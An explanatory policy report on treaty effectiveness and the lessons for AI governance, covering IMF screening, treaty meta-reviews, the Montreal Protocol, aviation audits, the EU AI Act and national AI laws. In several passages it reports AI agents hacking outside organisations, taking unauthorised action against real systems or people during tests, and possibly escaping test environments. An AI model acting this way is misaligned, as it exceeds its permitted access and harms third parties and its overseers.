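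*Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (Von Stein 2005) used yearly data on up to 133 IMF members from 1967 to 1997. Signatories restricted payments in 26 per cent of yearly observations (350 of 1,354), compared with 76 per cent (1,326 of 1,746) for countries that had not signed. Signing does not explain the whole gap, because countries often lifted their restrictions before they signed, as the IMF usually encouraged them to do. Among countries that eventually signed, the share with restrictions fell from 70 to 31 per cent during roughly the four years before signing.

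The political scientist Beth Simmons had tried to address this problem in 2000 by adjusting for measurable differences between countries, such as economic growth and the use of IMF credit. She estimated that signing made restrictions up to 27 percentage points less likely. Von Stein objected that no dataset measures how committed a government is to open markets, and that this commitment probably affects both whether it signs and whether it uses restrictions. Von Stein therefore modeled the two decisions together, allowing for unmeasured influences on both. The estimated effect fell to 13 points in the first year after a country lifted its restrictions, and almost disappeared after that.

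Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, replied that a treaty can screen out unreliable governments and still constrain those that join. Governments may also have lifted their restrictions early because they intended to sign. In that case, some of the change before signing is an effect of the treaty, and an estimate that leaves it out understates the treaty's effect.

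Simmons and Hopkins also found that von Stein's model included a variable that almost perfectly predicted whether a country had signed, which makes its estimates unreliable. When they reran the model without allowing for unmeasured influences, the estimated effect in the first year was 13.7 points, compared with 9.8 points in their version that allowed for them. Selection therefore explained only a small part of the gap between the two studies. Most of the gap came from other choices, particularly how each study handled the time since a country's last restriction.

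For their own estimate, they matched between 42 and 47 signatories with countries that had not signed. The countries in each pair had restricted payments equally often over the previous four years and were similar in trade membership and openness to foreign capital.

| Comparison | Estimated reduction in the chance of restrictions |
|---|---|
| All signatories with all non-signatories | 50 percentage points |
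| Simmons's original study, adjusting for measured differences | Up to 27 points |
| von Stein, also allowing for unmeasured differences | 13 points in the first year, then almost none |
| Simmons and Hopkins, matching similar countries | 24 points in the year after signing |

The last figure has a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 4 to 43 points, which includes von Stein's 13. Matching also cannot remove differences that nobody measured. Signing probably had some effect of its own, perhaps a modest one, but much less than the raw gap of 50 points.

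Screening can be useful even if it changes nobody's behaviour. Von Stein suggests that Article VIII helped investors because only governments ready to comply would go to the trouble of joining. An AI treaty could admit only countries with a working testing law and a competent regulator, and chip exporters could then treat membership as evidence that a country was a safe customer. Such a treaty would do nothing about a dangerous developer in a country that stayed out.

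### A review of 224 studies

The IMF dispute concerns one article of one treaty, but a 2022 review by Steven Hoffman and co-authors in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* looked at treaties in general. They searched for every quantitative study of the effects of any treaty between more than two countries, found 224, and pooled the results of the 82 of higher quality. *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, by Poirier and Hoffman, summarises the review for policymakers. *Lessons for COP30*, an Earth.Org article, exaggerates the review's scale by describing an analysis of 250,000 agreements, which is roughly the number of treaties in existence.

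Treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects. The pooled results showed no measurable benefit from treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues or security, and some treaties may have done harm. The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child had the worst results, including an association with more child labour.

The team also compared four design features of treaties outside trade and finance. Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency made no detectable difference. Enforcement mechanisms, such as financial sanctions or expulsion, were the only feature associated with better results. This supports Downs and colleagues and weakens the case for relying mainly on transparency. The team's published research plan, *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, already included a comparison of enforcement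 mechanisms, so they probably did not go looking for this result after seeing the data.

However, the comparison rests on very few treaties. Down To Earth's *More harm than good* reports that 9 of the 20 trade and finance treaties had enforcement mechanisms, along with 2 of the 5 environmental treaties and none of the 28 others. Outside trade and finance, only two of 33 treaties had them. If those two had more money or public support than the rest, the effects of these advantages would be mistaken for the effects of penalties. Trade and finance would allow a better comparison because almost half the treaties there had enforcement mechanisms, but Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?* reports that enforcement mattered only outside that field.

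The scoring method is another reason for caution. To combine outcomes as different as trade flows and torture, the team converted each result into a Z-statistic by dividing the estimate by its standard error (its margin of uncertainty). A two-point improvement with a standard error of half a point scores 4, while a ten-point improvement with a standard error of five points scores only 2. A high score can therefore mean that researchers measured a small effect very precisely.

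Some of the findings are also odd. The studies associate GATT, a tariff agreement, with less child labour, and the treaty on children's rights with more child labour. Trade may have made families richer, and repressive governments may have signed the children's treaty for the diplomatic credit, as Poirier and Hoffman suggest. But selection could easily produce these results too, because countries that joined GATT differed from others in many ways, and almost every country has joined the children's treaty, which leaves few outsiders for comparison.

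Poirier and Hoffman conclude that new treaties outside trade and finance are unlikely to be worth the effort without enforcement mechanisms. This goes beyond their evidence, because a treaty can have an effect that a few studies fail to measure. For example, a security treaty may prevent a war that researchers cannot count because it never happened.

The review also found larger effects when researchers measured from the date of signing rather than from ratification or entry into force. Poirier and Hoffman think the negotiations themselves may change how governments behave. If so, drafting an AI treaty could do some good before it legally binds anyone. The IMF data suggest another possible explanation, that governments often sign just after they have changed for other reasons.

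### Legal force without enforcement

Most of this research compares treaty members with non-members, or the same states before and after joining. It does not compare a binding rule with a recommendation with the same content, which would be the fairest test of legal force.

A recommendation can fail to change what countries do. Four years after the WHO adopted a voluntary code on recruiting foreign health workers, most of the people interviewed in four high-income countries said it had caused no significant change in policy, according to *Empirically evaluating the WHO global code of practice on the international recruitment*. A binding code might also have failed, since the recruiting countries would still have needed the workers.

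The International Health Regulations are binding, but checking compliance depends mainly on governments' reports on themselves. *Adoption of pandemic treaty is historic*, a commentary on the WHO's 2025 pandemic agreement, notes that experts routinely question these reports because governments can manipulate them. Outside evaluations are voluntary. An AI treaty that relied on the same kind of report would create a legal duty but give other governments little idea of who was meeting it.

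Trade treaties may do better because their members have a direct interest in enforcing them. *Strategies for achieving global collective action on antimicrobial resistance* explains that WTO members exchange concessions, so a country that loses sales to an illegal tariff has a reason to complain and can withdraw concessions of its own in return. Human rights treaties involve no such exchange, because one government's mistreatment of its citizens rarely harms another government.

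AI falls between the two. If a developer skipped a safety test and its model then helped someone attack a power grid, other countries would suffer, so they would have a reason to object. But skipping their own tests in response would add to the danger. Disarmament is a closer parallel than trade because every state has an interest in the others complying, and the usual remedy in disarmament is independent inspection.

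### Why the Montreal Protocol worked

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is the best example of an environmental treaty that worked. *Lessons for COP30* credits it with phasing out 98 per cent of ozone-depleting substances worldwide. The most important of these were chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators, aerosol cans and foam.

Downs and colleagues doubted that the treaty had achieved much. They cited economists who thought it only formalized cuts that polluters were already willing to make, and noted that most of the reductions came before ratification. This criticism is fairly strong when applied to the first version of the treaty, which required developed countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the 1990s. It is much weaker when applied to the complete phase-out, agreed in 1990 and later moved forward to 1996, or to the cuts in developing countries,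 where use was still growing. Substitutes, aid and trade restrictions all helped, but each mattered to different countries.

Substitutes mattered most to the countries that made the most CFCs. DuPont, the largest producer, announced in 1988 that it would stop making CFCs, and it expected to sell the alternatives. A global ban suited DuPont because rivals could no longer undercut it with CFCs, which were cheaper. DuPont had largely dropped its research on substitutes around 1980, when regulation looked unlikely, and resumed it in 1986, when a treaty looked likely. The prospect of binding rules therefore helped to create the alternatives that later made complying with them affordable.

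For AI, this condition depends on what a treaty prohibits. If it bans the release of untested models, developers can still sell tested ones, and the main effect on them is delay. A strict rule might also encourage investment in better tests, as the ozone talks encouraged investment in new refrigerants. A treaty that limited how capable models could become would be much harder to sustain, because governments that want the most powerful system for military or economic reasons have no substitute for it.

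Aid mattered most to China and India. Neither signed in 1987, and both wanted help with the cost of switching. Governments agreed on the aid fund in 1990, and China joined the treaty in 1991, followed by India in 1992. The timing suggests the money mattered, although both also faced the threat of trade restrictions.

AI aid would mostly train regulators and pay for testing, since few poor countries have frontier developers to compensate. That would be cheap compared with closing factories, and it would address the lack of capacity that worries Chayes and Chayes. But no plausible fund could buy the cooperation of the United States or China. They might care more about access to each other's chips or rare earths, or about a credible promise that the other would also slow down.

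The effect of the trade restrictions is the hardest to isolate, because so many countries joined the treaty that members seldom had to use them. The restrictions probably mattered most to exporting countries that had not joined at first, such as South Korea, which sold cars and electronics that contained CFCs or were made with them, and which joined in 1992. The threat was credible because the treaty had the support of the United States, the European Community and Japan, which together made most of the world's CFCs and bought a lot of other countries' exports.

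AI differs most from the ozone case in the position of the main producers. The main producers of ozone-depleting chemicals were inside the Montreal Protocol and could put pressure on everyone else. The United States, which has many of the leading AI developers, rejects global governance of AI. A coalition of customers could still refuse to buy untested models, but it would give up products it could not easily replace.

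Russia's case later showed that aid and trade pressure could work together on a country that had already joined. In 1995 Russia told the other parties that it would miss the deadline for ending CFC production. They limited its exports of the chemicals, and donors paid to close its factories, which stopped production in 2000. The case supports both sides of the dispute over compliance. Russia lacked the means to comply, as Chayes and Chayes would expect, but the other governments used trade restrictions as well as aid.

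Another advantage of the ozone treaty was that CFCs can be detected in the air. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one type, CFC-11, had been rising since about 2012, although production should have ended. Using measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan, scientists traced much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese authorities cracked down on illegal producers, and global emissions fell sharply. The scientists could find the breach without any factory's permission, whereas an AI developer that skips a safety test releases nothing that a foreign monitoring station could measure.

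## How national institutions carry out international rules

Scientists traced the CFC-11 emissions, but only Chinese officials could close the factories. Most international rules likewise depend on national officials, and can fail at any of several steps between the treaty and an order that a company must obey.

### From a treaty to an order

| Step | What has to happen | How it commonly fails |
|---|---|---|
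| Domestic law | The legislature turns the state's duty into a duty on companies | It acts late or writes in exemptions |
| Competent authority | The law names a body and lets it give orders | The body that understands the subject has no such power |
| Staff and technical access | The authority hires people who can judge the evidence, and obtains it | Companies pay better and hold the data |
| Inspection | Officials check what companies actually do | Officials rely on the companies' own reports |
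| Penalty | The authority fines a company or withdraws its permission to operate | The fine is small, or the company is too important to shut out |
| Court review | Judges uphold the order | Judges narrow the law or take years to decide |

The United States was slow to adopt the domestic law and rules needed to carry out the Chemical Weapons Convention, which it had helped to negotiate. The treaty took effect in April 1997. Congress passed the implementing law in October 1998, and the Commerce Department published its rules for chemical companies only at the end of 1999. International inspectors made their first visits to US commercial plants in May 2000. The United States also reserved the right to refuse an inspection on national security grounds and barred inspectors from sending samples to laboratories abroad.

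A prosecution under the same law later failed at the last step, in court. Prosecutors had charged a Pennsylvania woman who put toxic chemicals on a rival's door, car and mailbox. The Supreme Court threw out her conviction in 2014 because it doubted that Congress had meant a law on chemical weapons to cover a local assault. Long delays in court can weaken enforcement as much as losing a case. The European Commission fined Intel €1.06 billion in 2009 for abusing its market power, and Intel won the final appeal 15 years later, in 2024.

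### How an aviation standard reaches an airline

Civil aviation has one of the most complete versions of this chain. The Chicago Convention of 1944 set up the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), which sets technical standards on matters such as pilots' licences, airworthiness and air traffic control. Its Council adopts each standard by a two-thirds vote, and the standard takes effect unless a majority of member states register disapproval.

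Under Article 38, a government that finds it impracticable to comply with a standard may still keep its own rule, but it must notify ICAO of the difference, within 60 days if the standard is an amended one. Other countries then know what to expect from its airlines and airports. The United States files a long list of differences. The system depends on complete and accurate notices, though, and a small regulator may not have the staff to compare thousands of standards with its own rules.

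The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) sets standards for aviation, and national authorities license airlines. If ICAO adopts a standard on pilot fatigue, for example, a member country's transport ministry writes a limit on working hours into national regulations. The country's aviation authority then approves each airline's schedules and sends inspectors to check the rosters. An airline that overworks its pilots breaks national law, and only the national authority can suspend or revoke the certificate it needs to fly.

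This arrangement works badly if Norland's authority is weak, and for decades no international body routinely checked national authorities. ICAO began voluntary assessments in the 1990s and made regular audits mandatory in 1999. The auditors examine the authority rather than the airlines, and they cover eight areas: legislation, detailed regulations, the authority's organisation, qualified staff, technical guidance, licensing, surveillance, and whether the authority resolves the problems it finds.

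A country's score is the percentage of applicable audit questions on which it meets the standard, and the world average is around 70 per cent. A respectable score can hide a serious weakness, such as having excellent laws but hardly any inspectors. Auditors usually find the biggest gaps in qualified staff. If they find an immediate danger, they declare a "significant safety concern" and ICAO tells all its members, but it cannot ground the country's aircraft.

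### American safety ratings

National authorities can keep out foreign airlines whose home regulators fall short of the standards set by the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO). In January 1990 a Colombian airliner ran out of fuel and crashed on Long Island, killing 73 people. Two years later the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began assessing whether the regulators of countries whose airlines flew to the United States met ICAO standards. The Chicago Convention allows this, because countries have to recognise one another's certificates and licences only if the requirements for issuing them meet the minimum standards.

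The FAA puts each country it assesses in one of two categories. Airlines from a Category 2 country can usually keep their existing flights to the United States but cannot add new ones, and American airlines cannot sell seats on those flights under their own codes. The rating applies to every airline the country regulates, however safe that airline is.

When the FAA downgraded Mexico's aviation safety rating to Category 2 in May 2021, Mexican airlines could not open new routes to the United States until the rating was restored in September 2023. American airlines could still add flights to Mexico. Mexican airlines therefore lost business because of their regulator's failings, which gave them a reason to want a better regulator. India was in Category 2 from January 2014 to April 2015. One of its problems was a shortage of full-time flight inspectors, and the government approved 75 new posts.

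Thailand's case shows how national penalties can reinforce an international audit. ICAO's auditors found a significant safety concern in early 2015. Japan and South Korea soon blocked new flights by Thai airlines, and the FAA downgraded Thailand's safety rating to Category 2 in December. Thailand replaced its aviation department with a new authority and made its airlines repeat certification. ICAO lifted its warning in October 2017, but the FAA did not restore the rating until April 2025. The Japanese and Korean restrictions probably hurt more than the FAA downgrade, since Thai Airways had already ended its last route to the United States.

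In each case, ICAO wrote the standards, but a national authority restricted access to its own market under its own law. These cases show how a breach can bring penalties even when the body that wrote the standards has no power over airlines. The FATF grey list works similarly, except that banks rather than governments impose the penalties. The cases do not prove that the ratings caused the reforms, because ICAO was pressing India and Thailand at the same time.

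The threat of losing access to foreign airports works mainly on countries whose airlines need them. No small country could use that threat against the United States, whose regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), has also had failures. The FAA had let Boeing employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX before two of the aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. China grounded the plane the day after the second crash, and the FAA followed two days later. Other regulators then carried out their own reviews instead of accepting the FAA's judgment. If American officials certified American AI models, foreign governments might have the same doubts, but few of them could check the work.

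### The EU AI Act

The European Union comes closest to using market access in this way for AI. Its AI Act applies to companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU, wherever they are based. Providers of the most advanced models must notify the European Commission, assess and reduce systemic risks, and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model belongs to this group if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. The 100,000-chip data centre in the earlier example would pass that figure in about three days.

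The Commission enforces these duties through its AI Office instead of leaving them to 27 national regulators. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, describes three powers, from weakest to strongest. The AI Office can demand documents and information. It can evaluate a model, with help from independent experts and access to the source code. It can then require the provider to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A provider can also offer commitments, which the Commission can make legally binding and accept in place of further action.

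The duties and powers start on different dates. The EU changed some of these dates in 2026 by adopting a package of amendments called the AI Omnibus.

| Date | What begins to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on certain AI practices |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties on providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's power to enforce those duties |
| 2 December 2026 | New bans on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent |
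| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for general-purpose models already on the market before August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for high-risk AI systems, originally due in August 2026 |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk systems built into regulated products, originally due in August 2027 |

The Omnibus postponed rules for AI in sensitive uses, such as hiring and credit, but did not change the enforcement date for frontier models (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026). Older models have a later deadline (WSGR Data Advisor, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026).

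The first test came almost immediately. Reuters reported on 31 July that the Commission was talking to OpenAI and Anthropic about hacking by their models (Foo, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*). The cases were the OpenAI attack on Hugging Face and an Anthropic model's unauthorised access to three outside organisations during testing.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). The Commission explained that not every provider received one because it had already been in close dialogue with some developers (Nemko Digital, *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests*, 2026). In October Euronews reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were among the recipients. Both had voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office judged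 these insufficient (Constantin, *AI must remain under human direction*, 2026). By early December the Commission had announced no fine or recall under these powers.

A slow start was predictable, because the European Commission describes "technical compliance dialogues" with providers as its "first tool of choice" and keeps its formal powers for cases where these are not enough. Enforcement of the EU's Digital Services Act also began slowly. The Act's duties on the largest online platforms took effect in August 2023, and the first fine, against X, came in December 2025. Two years would be a long time to leave a dangerous AI model on the market, although the AI Office could restrict a model without first imposing a fine.

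### Where European enforcement could fail

The most awkward problem in the OpenAI and Anthropic cases is that the Act may not apply to them. It does not cover research, testing or development before a company puts a model on the market, and lawyers told Constantin's outlet that this puts the incidents outside the AI Office's powers. The exemption does not extend to testing in real-world conditions, so the Commission might reply that an agent loose in another company's network counts as such testing. But the drafters did not have escaped agents in mind when they wrote that clause, and a court may have to decide.

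Control over market access also has less force over a model that is still in testing. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said in September that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models", as Cornelißen (2026) reports in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*. That could stop a company from selling a model in Paris, but would not by itself stop the company from running it in San Francisco. Aviation has less of this problem, because an aircraft that stays out of European airspace is unlikely to hurt anyone in Europe.

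The AI Office is also short of staff. Agence Europe reported that 40 of its 140 employees worked on AI safety, and The Next Web reported that the unit that uses the new powers had 36 people. Christoph cites the think tank Pour Demain's recommendation that the EU have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030. The office can hire outside evaluators, but few people are qualified to test frontier models, and the developers want to hire them too.

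Before August, access to AI models depended on developers' goodwill. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, describes a months-long wait for access to Anthropic's Mythos model. The AI Office can now require access, which removes one excuse for delay. Stan also mentions American tariff threats, which could make the Commission hesitate to use its strongest powers against an American company.

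The EU's detailed safety rules for general-purpose AI models are in a voluntary code, the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which explains how to meet the AI Act's duties. Most leading providers have signed it, but Meta has not. Signatories can rely on the code to help demonstrate compliance. Following an official European technical standard would give a company a stronger benefit, a legal presumption that it complies, but no such standard exists yet for general-purpose models. Companies that have not signed the code must still meet the Act's duties, but they can argue about what those duties require.

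### American and Chinese law

No general federal statute in the United States requires developers to test a frontier model before release. In October 2023, President Joe Biden ordered developers to report safety test results for models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but Donald Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests models by agreement with their developers. Congress would therefore have to pass a new law before any federal agency could enforce a treaty duty to test.

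States have gone further. California's Senate Bill 53, which took effect in January 2026, applies its main duties to developers that train models above the same 10^26 threshold and have annual revenue of more than $500 million. They must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. New York's RAISE Act will add similar duties in 2027, according to Sofi's *The World Has Arms Control Regimes* (2026).

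California's law requires developers to keep their own promises but largely lets them decide what to promise. The €1.5 billion European fine in the earlier example is well over a thousand times California's maximum for one violation. State laws also face federal opposition. In December 2025, Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, but the prospect of litigation may discourage other states from passing similar laws.

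Unlike the United States, China requires a company to pass a security assessment and register its algorithm with the authorities before it offers the public a generative AI service capable of influencing public opinion. The rules took effect in August 2023, and 302 services had registered by the end of 2024. Officials can order a company that breaks the rules to suspend its service.

China's tests are also unusually specific. A technical document that its information security standards committee published in 2024 tells companies to build a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. When assessors sample 1,000 of them, at least 90 per cent of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 per cent of a separate set of questions it should not answer.

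Most of this system concerns a model's public output, including whether it threatens state power or "core socialist values". The 2023 rules do not cover models that a company develops and uses only internally. A Chinese developer could therefore pass the political tests without anyone checking whether an agent might escape from a laboratory. Still, China could add an internationally agreed safety test to its existing approval process, whereas the United States would first have to create such a process.

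### Institutes that can test but not order

Many governments have set up an institute that can evaluate frontier models without first giving any authority power over the developers. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) found a body with an evaluation mandate in 11 of the jurisdictions it studied, but only the European AI Office could act on its findings.

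The UK AI Security Institute is probably the best known of the others. It tests models for dangerous capabilities and tries to defeat their safeguards, but it has no statutory mandate and examines models that companies choose to submit. If it finds a serious flaw, it can tell the developer and the government but cannot delay the release.

Access can be a problem even when a developer is willing to grant it. Schwab and colleagues cite complaints from outside evaluators that access is inconsistent and lasts days rather than weeks. Testing can also be dangerous. The British institute recorded 19 occasions, across ten test runs, when AI agents took unauthorised action against real systems or people. A national authority that wants to inspect frontier models needs secure facilities as well as expert staff.

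One argument for keeping AI testers separate from enforcers is that a developer may be more open with an institute that cannot fine it. US aviation separates these roles in accident investigation. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes and makes recommendations, but it cannot change the rules or ground an airline. The Department of Transportation must answer its recommendations in writing within 90 days, and the Federal Aviation Administration can turn them into orders. Most AI institutes have no regulator that must answer their recommendations. Requiring a regulator to respond might be easier than giving a research institute enforcement powers.

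The missing regulator also weakens the Paris Declaration, which covers only standards that national authorities set or recognise. The declaration does not cover an institute's test method, however good, until an authority adopts it.

### What twenty jurisdictions have written

Schwab and colleagues examined how much existing policy imposes a duty in 19 countries and territories, including the United Kingdom, Japan, India, Brazil and Kenya, and in the European Union. They call all twenty "middle powers", and none hosts a frontier developer by their definition. Their results do not cover American or Chinese law.

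Five researchers searched official sources in June and July 2026 and kept 101 documents, from criminal statutes to national strategies and unpassed bills. They divided these into provisions, normally one per section, on four subjects: assessing systemic risks, evaluating models, prohibiting uses or capabilities (and detecting breaches), and reporting serious incidents. An AI model helped extract most of the provisions, and a researcher checked each one against the original. They recorded 382 provisions and 205 gaps where a full search found nothing.

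The researchers coded the legal form of each document separately from the force of its wording. They counted a recommendation (a "should") as enforceable if the body that issued it has enforcement powers, and as unenforceable otherwise. A central bank's advice to the banks it supervises is usually enforceable under this rule, while a ministry's advice to the public is not.

| Wording of the provision | Number | Share of 382 |
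|---|---|---|
| Requirement ("must") | 94 | 25% |
| Standing duty of a public body | 27 | 7% |
| Prohibition | 64 | 17% |
| Enforceable recommendation | 55 | 14% |
| Unenforceable recommendation | 126 | 33% |
| Duty to report | 9 | 2% |
| Permission ("may") | 7 | 2% |

The study also gives a lower figure for enforceable recommendations. In a second coding field, Schwab and colleagues recorded the kind of accountability behind each "should". They counted 32 recommendations, or 8 per cent of all provisions, that work on a "comply or explain" basis and come from a body with enforcement powers. They call these the only recommendations with an enforcement route, but the first field contains 55, and they do not explain the difference of 23. Some recommendations may have come from a powerful regulator that did not ask anyone to comply or explain. The safest reading is that between 8 and 14 per cent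 of provisions are recommendations that an authority could back with its powers.

Most of the 94 requirements are in documents that are not legally binding, such as purchasing guidelines, or in bills that have not passed. Of all the provisions counted, 85, or 22 per cent, are in binding law. The European Union has 26 of these and Brazil has 18. Ten of the twenty jurisdictions have none of their own, but they include France and Germany, where EU law binds companies.

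Very little of this law applies to companies that build models. Of 136 provisions on evaluation, six are in binding law, and only two of those apply to developers, one in the EU AI Act and the other in South Korea's AI law. The study's abstract says no jurisdiction outside the EU has such a provision, but its detailed findings include the Korean one. Outside the EU, no developer has a binding duty to report a serious incident. Of 127 prohibitions, 56 per cent specify no way to detect a breach.

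The two jurisdictions that bind developers, the European Union and South Korea, disagree about which models should face extra duties. South Korea sets its threshold at 10^26 operations, ten times the EU figure, and a model must also be state of the art and pose a severe risk. The same model can therefore face extra duties in the EU but not in South Korea. An international body could help just by getting governments to agree on a threshold.

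The counts do not measure how strong a country's rules are, because a rule split into five sections counts as five provisions. The categories come partly from European law, which helps explain why the EU's rules look complete. Guidance can also work like a binding rule in practice. A Japanese expert told the researchers that companies understand ministry guidance to mean "obey", and an Emirati bank that ignores its central bank's AI guidance risks losing its licence. The study therefore probably understates the pressure on companies in countries like these, though mostly on those that use AI rather than develop it.

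### Governing models built elsewhere

A country without a frontier developer has to govern models made by companies it cannot license or tax, but it can still control what happens at home. Japan's government requires suppliers of generative AI to pass checks before it buys from them. Financial regulators do something similar for the firms they supervise, and four of their guidance documents contain 15 of the 55 enforceable recommendations in the study.

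An existing regulator can start carrying out international AI rules quickly because it already has powers and knows the companies. However, those powers cover only its original job. For example, a bank may have to report an AI failure that exposes customers' data or interrupts payments, but it may have no duty to report an agent that behaves dangerously without doing either.

Anton Leicht, an AI policy writer whose argument the study discusses, thinks middle powers should accept this and focus on how people use AI. He considers it counterproductive for them to try to constrain frontier developers through domestic law. Most of what the twenty jurisdictions have written already fits his advice. However, controlling use comes too late for some dangers. A hospital can refuse to buy an unsafe model, but it can't prevent one from escaping during a test abroad.

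It is disputed whether a large market's rules can change the AI model itself. European privacy law spread partly because companies had rebuilt their data systems to comply and saw no reason to run a weaker version elsewhere. The study's literature review includes a sceptical argument that AI companies can sell the same model everywhere and give European customers more paperwork. Others answer that the safety measures in the EU's code apply to the model, and that making a separate model for each market would cost too much. The sceptical argument seems stronger for risk reports and documentation, and the reply seems stronger for safeguards that developers build in during training.

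Smaller countries could also pass evidence to a more powerful authority. If Kenya collected reports of serious AI incidents in the same categories as the EU, it could send them to the AI Office, which can demand an explanation from the developer. Kenya would get some enforcement without building its own system, but European officials would decide which cases to pursue. Some proposals go further and call for certifying whole countries, much as the FAA rates foreign aviation regulators. Certification would help only if countries with large markets agreed to restrict countries without it.

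### The chemical weapons inspectors and AI companies

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) has 193 member states, expert staff and the right to inspect chemical plants. In March 2026 it published a report on how AI affects its work. Sofi notes that AI tools can already help researchers find chemical pathways faster and with less expertise, which could also help someone trying to make a weapon.

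The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) cannot make an AI company submit its safety tests for review or disclose what its own testers found. OPCW inspectors can enter a chemical plant because national law requires the owner to declare certain chemicals and admit the inspectors. An AI developer that handles none of those chemicals has no such duty, even if its model might help someone design a nerve agent.

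Developers are doing some of this work themselves. Anthropic advertised for a specialist in chemical weapons and explosives, and OpenAI reportedly sought someone for a similar job. Sofi compares these specialists to international verification officers, except that they answer to company managers, who can overrule or dismiss them. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development if it could not show that its safety measures were adequate. It argued that a promise by one company does little good if its competitors keep developing.

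Sofi would require developers to submit their tests on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks to an outside body with the expertise to judge them. For chemical weapons, governments may not need a new treaty to start. The Chemical Weapons Convention already obliges each member to prohibit people and companies on its territory from helping anyone make such weapons, and to designate a national authority that deals with the OPCW. A government could build on this with a law requiring developers to test whether their models give this kind of help and to report the results to the national authority, which could ask the OPCW's experts to assess them. For most frontier models, the American or Chinese government would have to pass that law.

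## How advice does or does not change behaviour

If the OPCW's experts assessed a developer's safety tests, a government would still have to decide what to do about the result. Most advice from international AI bodies also depends on governments to decide how to respond. Researchers know quite a lot about who downloads and cites official advice, but much less about whose conduct it changes.

### From a report to changed conduct

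Five things usually have to happen for advice to work. Someone with influence over a decision has to read it and judge it usable. A government or company has to adopt it, and officials or engineers have to carry it out. Conduct then has to change as the advisers intended.

Suppose an international panel recommends testing whether AI agents try to escape from their test environments. An official in Norland thinks the ministry could use the report because it describes specific tests. The minister writes the tests into a regulation, and the regulator hires people to check the results. The advice could still fail if the regulation only requires developers to run the tests, because a developer could then release an agent that failed them.

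Some invented numbers show how quickly the losses add up. Suppose half of all recommendations reach a reader who matters, and those readers find half of them usable. Governments adopt a fifth of the usable ones, and officials carry out half of those well enough to change conduct. Then

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.025

so one recommendation in forty reaches the end. With these numbers, publicity has limited value. Getting every recommendation read would only double the result, to one in twenty, whereas getting governments to adopt every usable recommendation would raise it to one in eight.

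The four stages in the calculation are not independent, though. A ministry that asked for advice is more likely to read it, find it usable and act on it. If the chance of success were 0.7 at each stage, about 24 per cent of recommendations would get through, nearly ten times the earlier figure. Multiplying average rates from separate studies would hide this difference.

Scientific assessments of AI often contain no recommendations, so someone else has to turn their findings into advice that a government could adopt. The most prominent is the International AI Safety Report, chaired by Yoshua Bengio, which governments commissioned after the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park. It makes no specific policy recommendations, as the Australian Department of Industry's *International AI safety report 2026* (2025) points out. The UN panel's mandate also rules out prescribing policy.

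### Who reads official reports

Doemeland and Trevino (2014), in *Which World Bank Reports Are Widely Read?*, counted downloads from the World Bank's website for 1,611 policy reports from fiscal years 2008 to 2012. Nobody had downloaded 517 of them (32 per cent), and only 13 per cent had at least 250 downloads. They also looked for citations in Google Scholar, which covers government and think-tank publications as well as academic work. Of the 1,201 reports they checked there, 1,054 (88 per cent) had no citations.

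The Bank's staff were more positive. Those responsible for reports meant to inform or stimulate public debate judged that 46 per cent had fully met that aim. This rating was generous, since the reports averaged 110 downloads each.

Many of the World Bank's reports were for one government rather than the public. In a survey of clients, 77 per cent of the answers to one question indicated that the Bank's work had led to a change in policies, regulations or institutions. The Bank cited this result in a blog post to argue that the clients who commissioned the reports do read them.

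Doemeland and Trevino are more cautious about the survey. Bank staff could choose who answered, and the Bank got answers to this question for only 113 of 210 projects. If none of the other 97 projects changed anything, the share that did would fall to about 41 per cent. That would still be a lot of influence for documents with so few readers, if the clients were right about what caused the changes.

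The UN's figures are higher but follow a similar pattern. The UN's *Mandate Implementation Review* (2025) covers the more than 1,100 reports that the UN secretariat published in 2024. Nearly 65 per cent had fewer than 2,000 downloads, while the top 5 per cent had at least 5,500. António Guterres said that one in five had fewer than 1,000 and that "downloading doesn't necessarily mean reading", according to Cyprus Mail's *UN report finds United Nations reports are not widely read* (2025). A drafting note left in the pre-edited version of the review gives the share with fewer than 1,000 downloads as 10 per cent.

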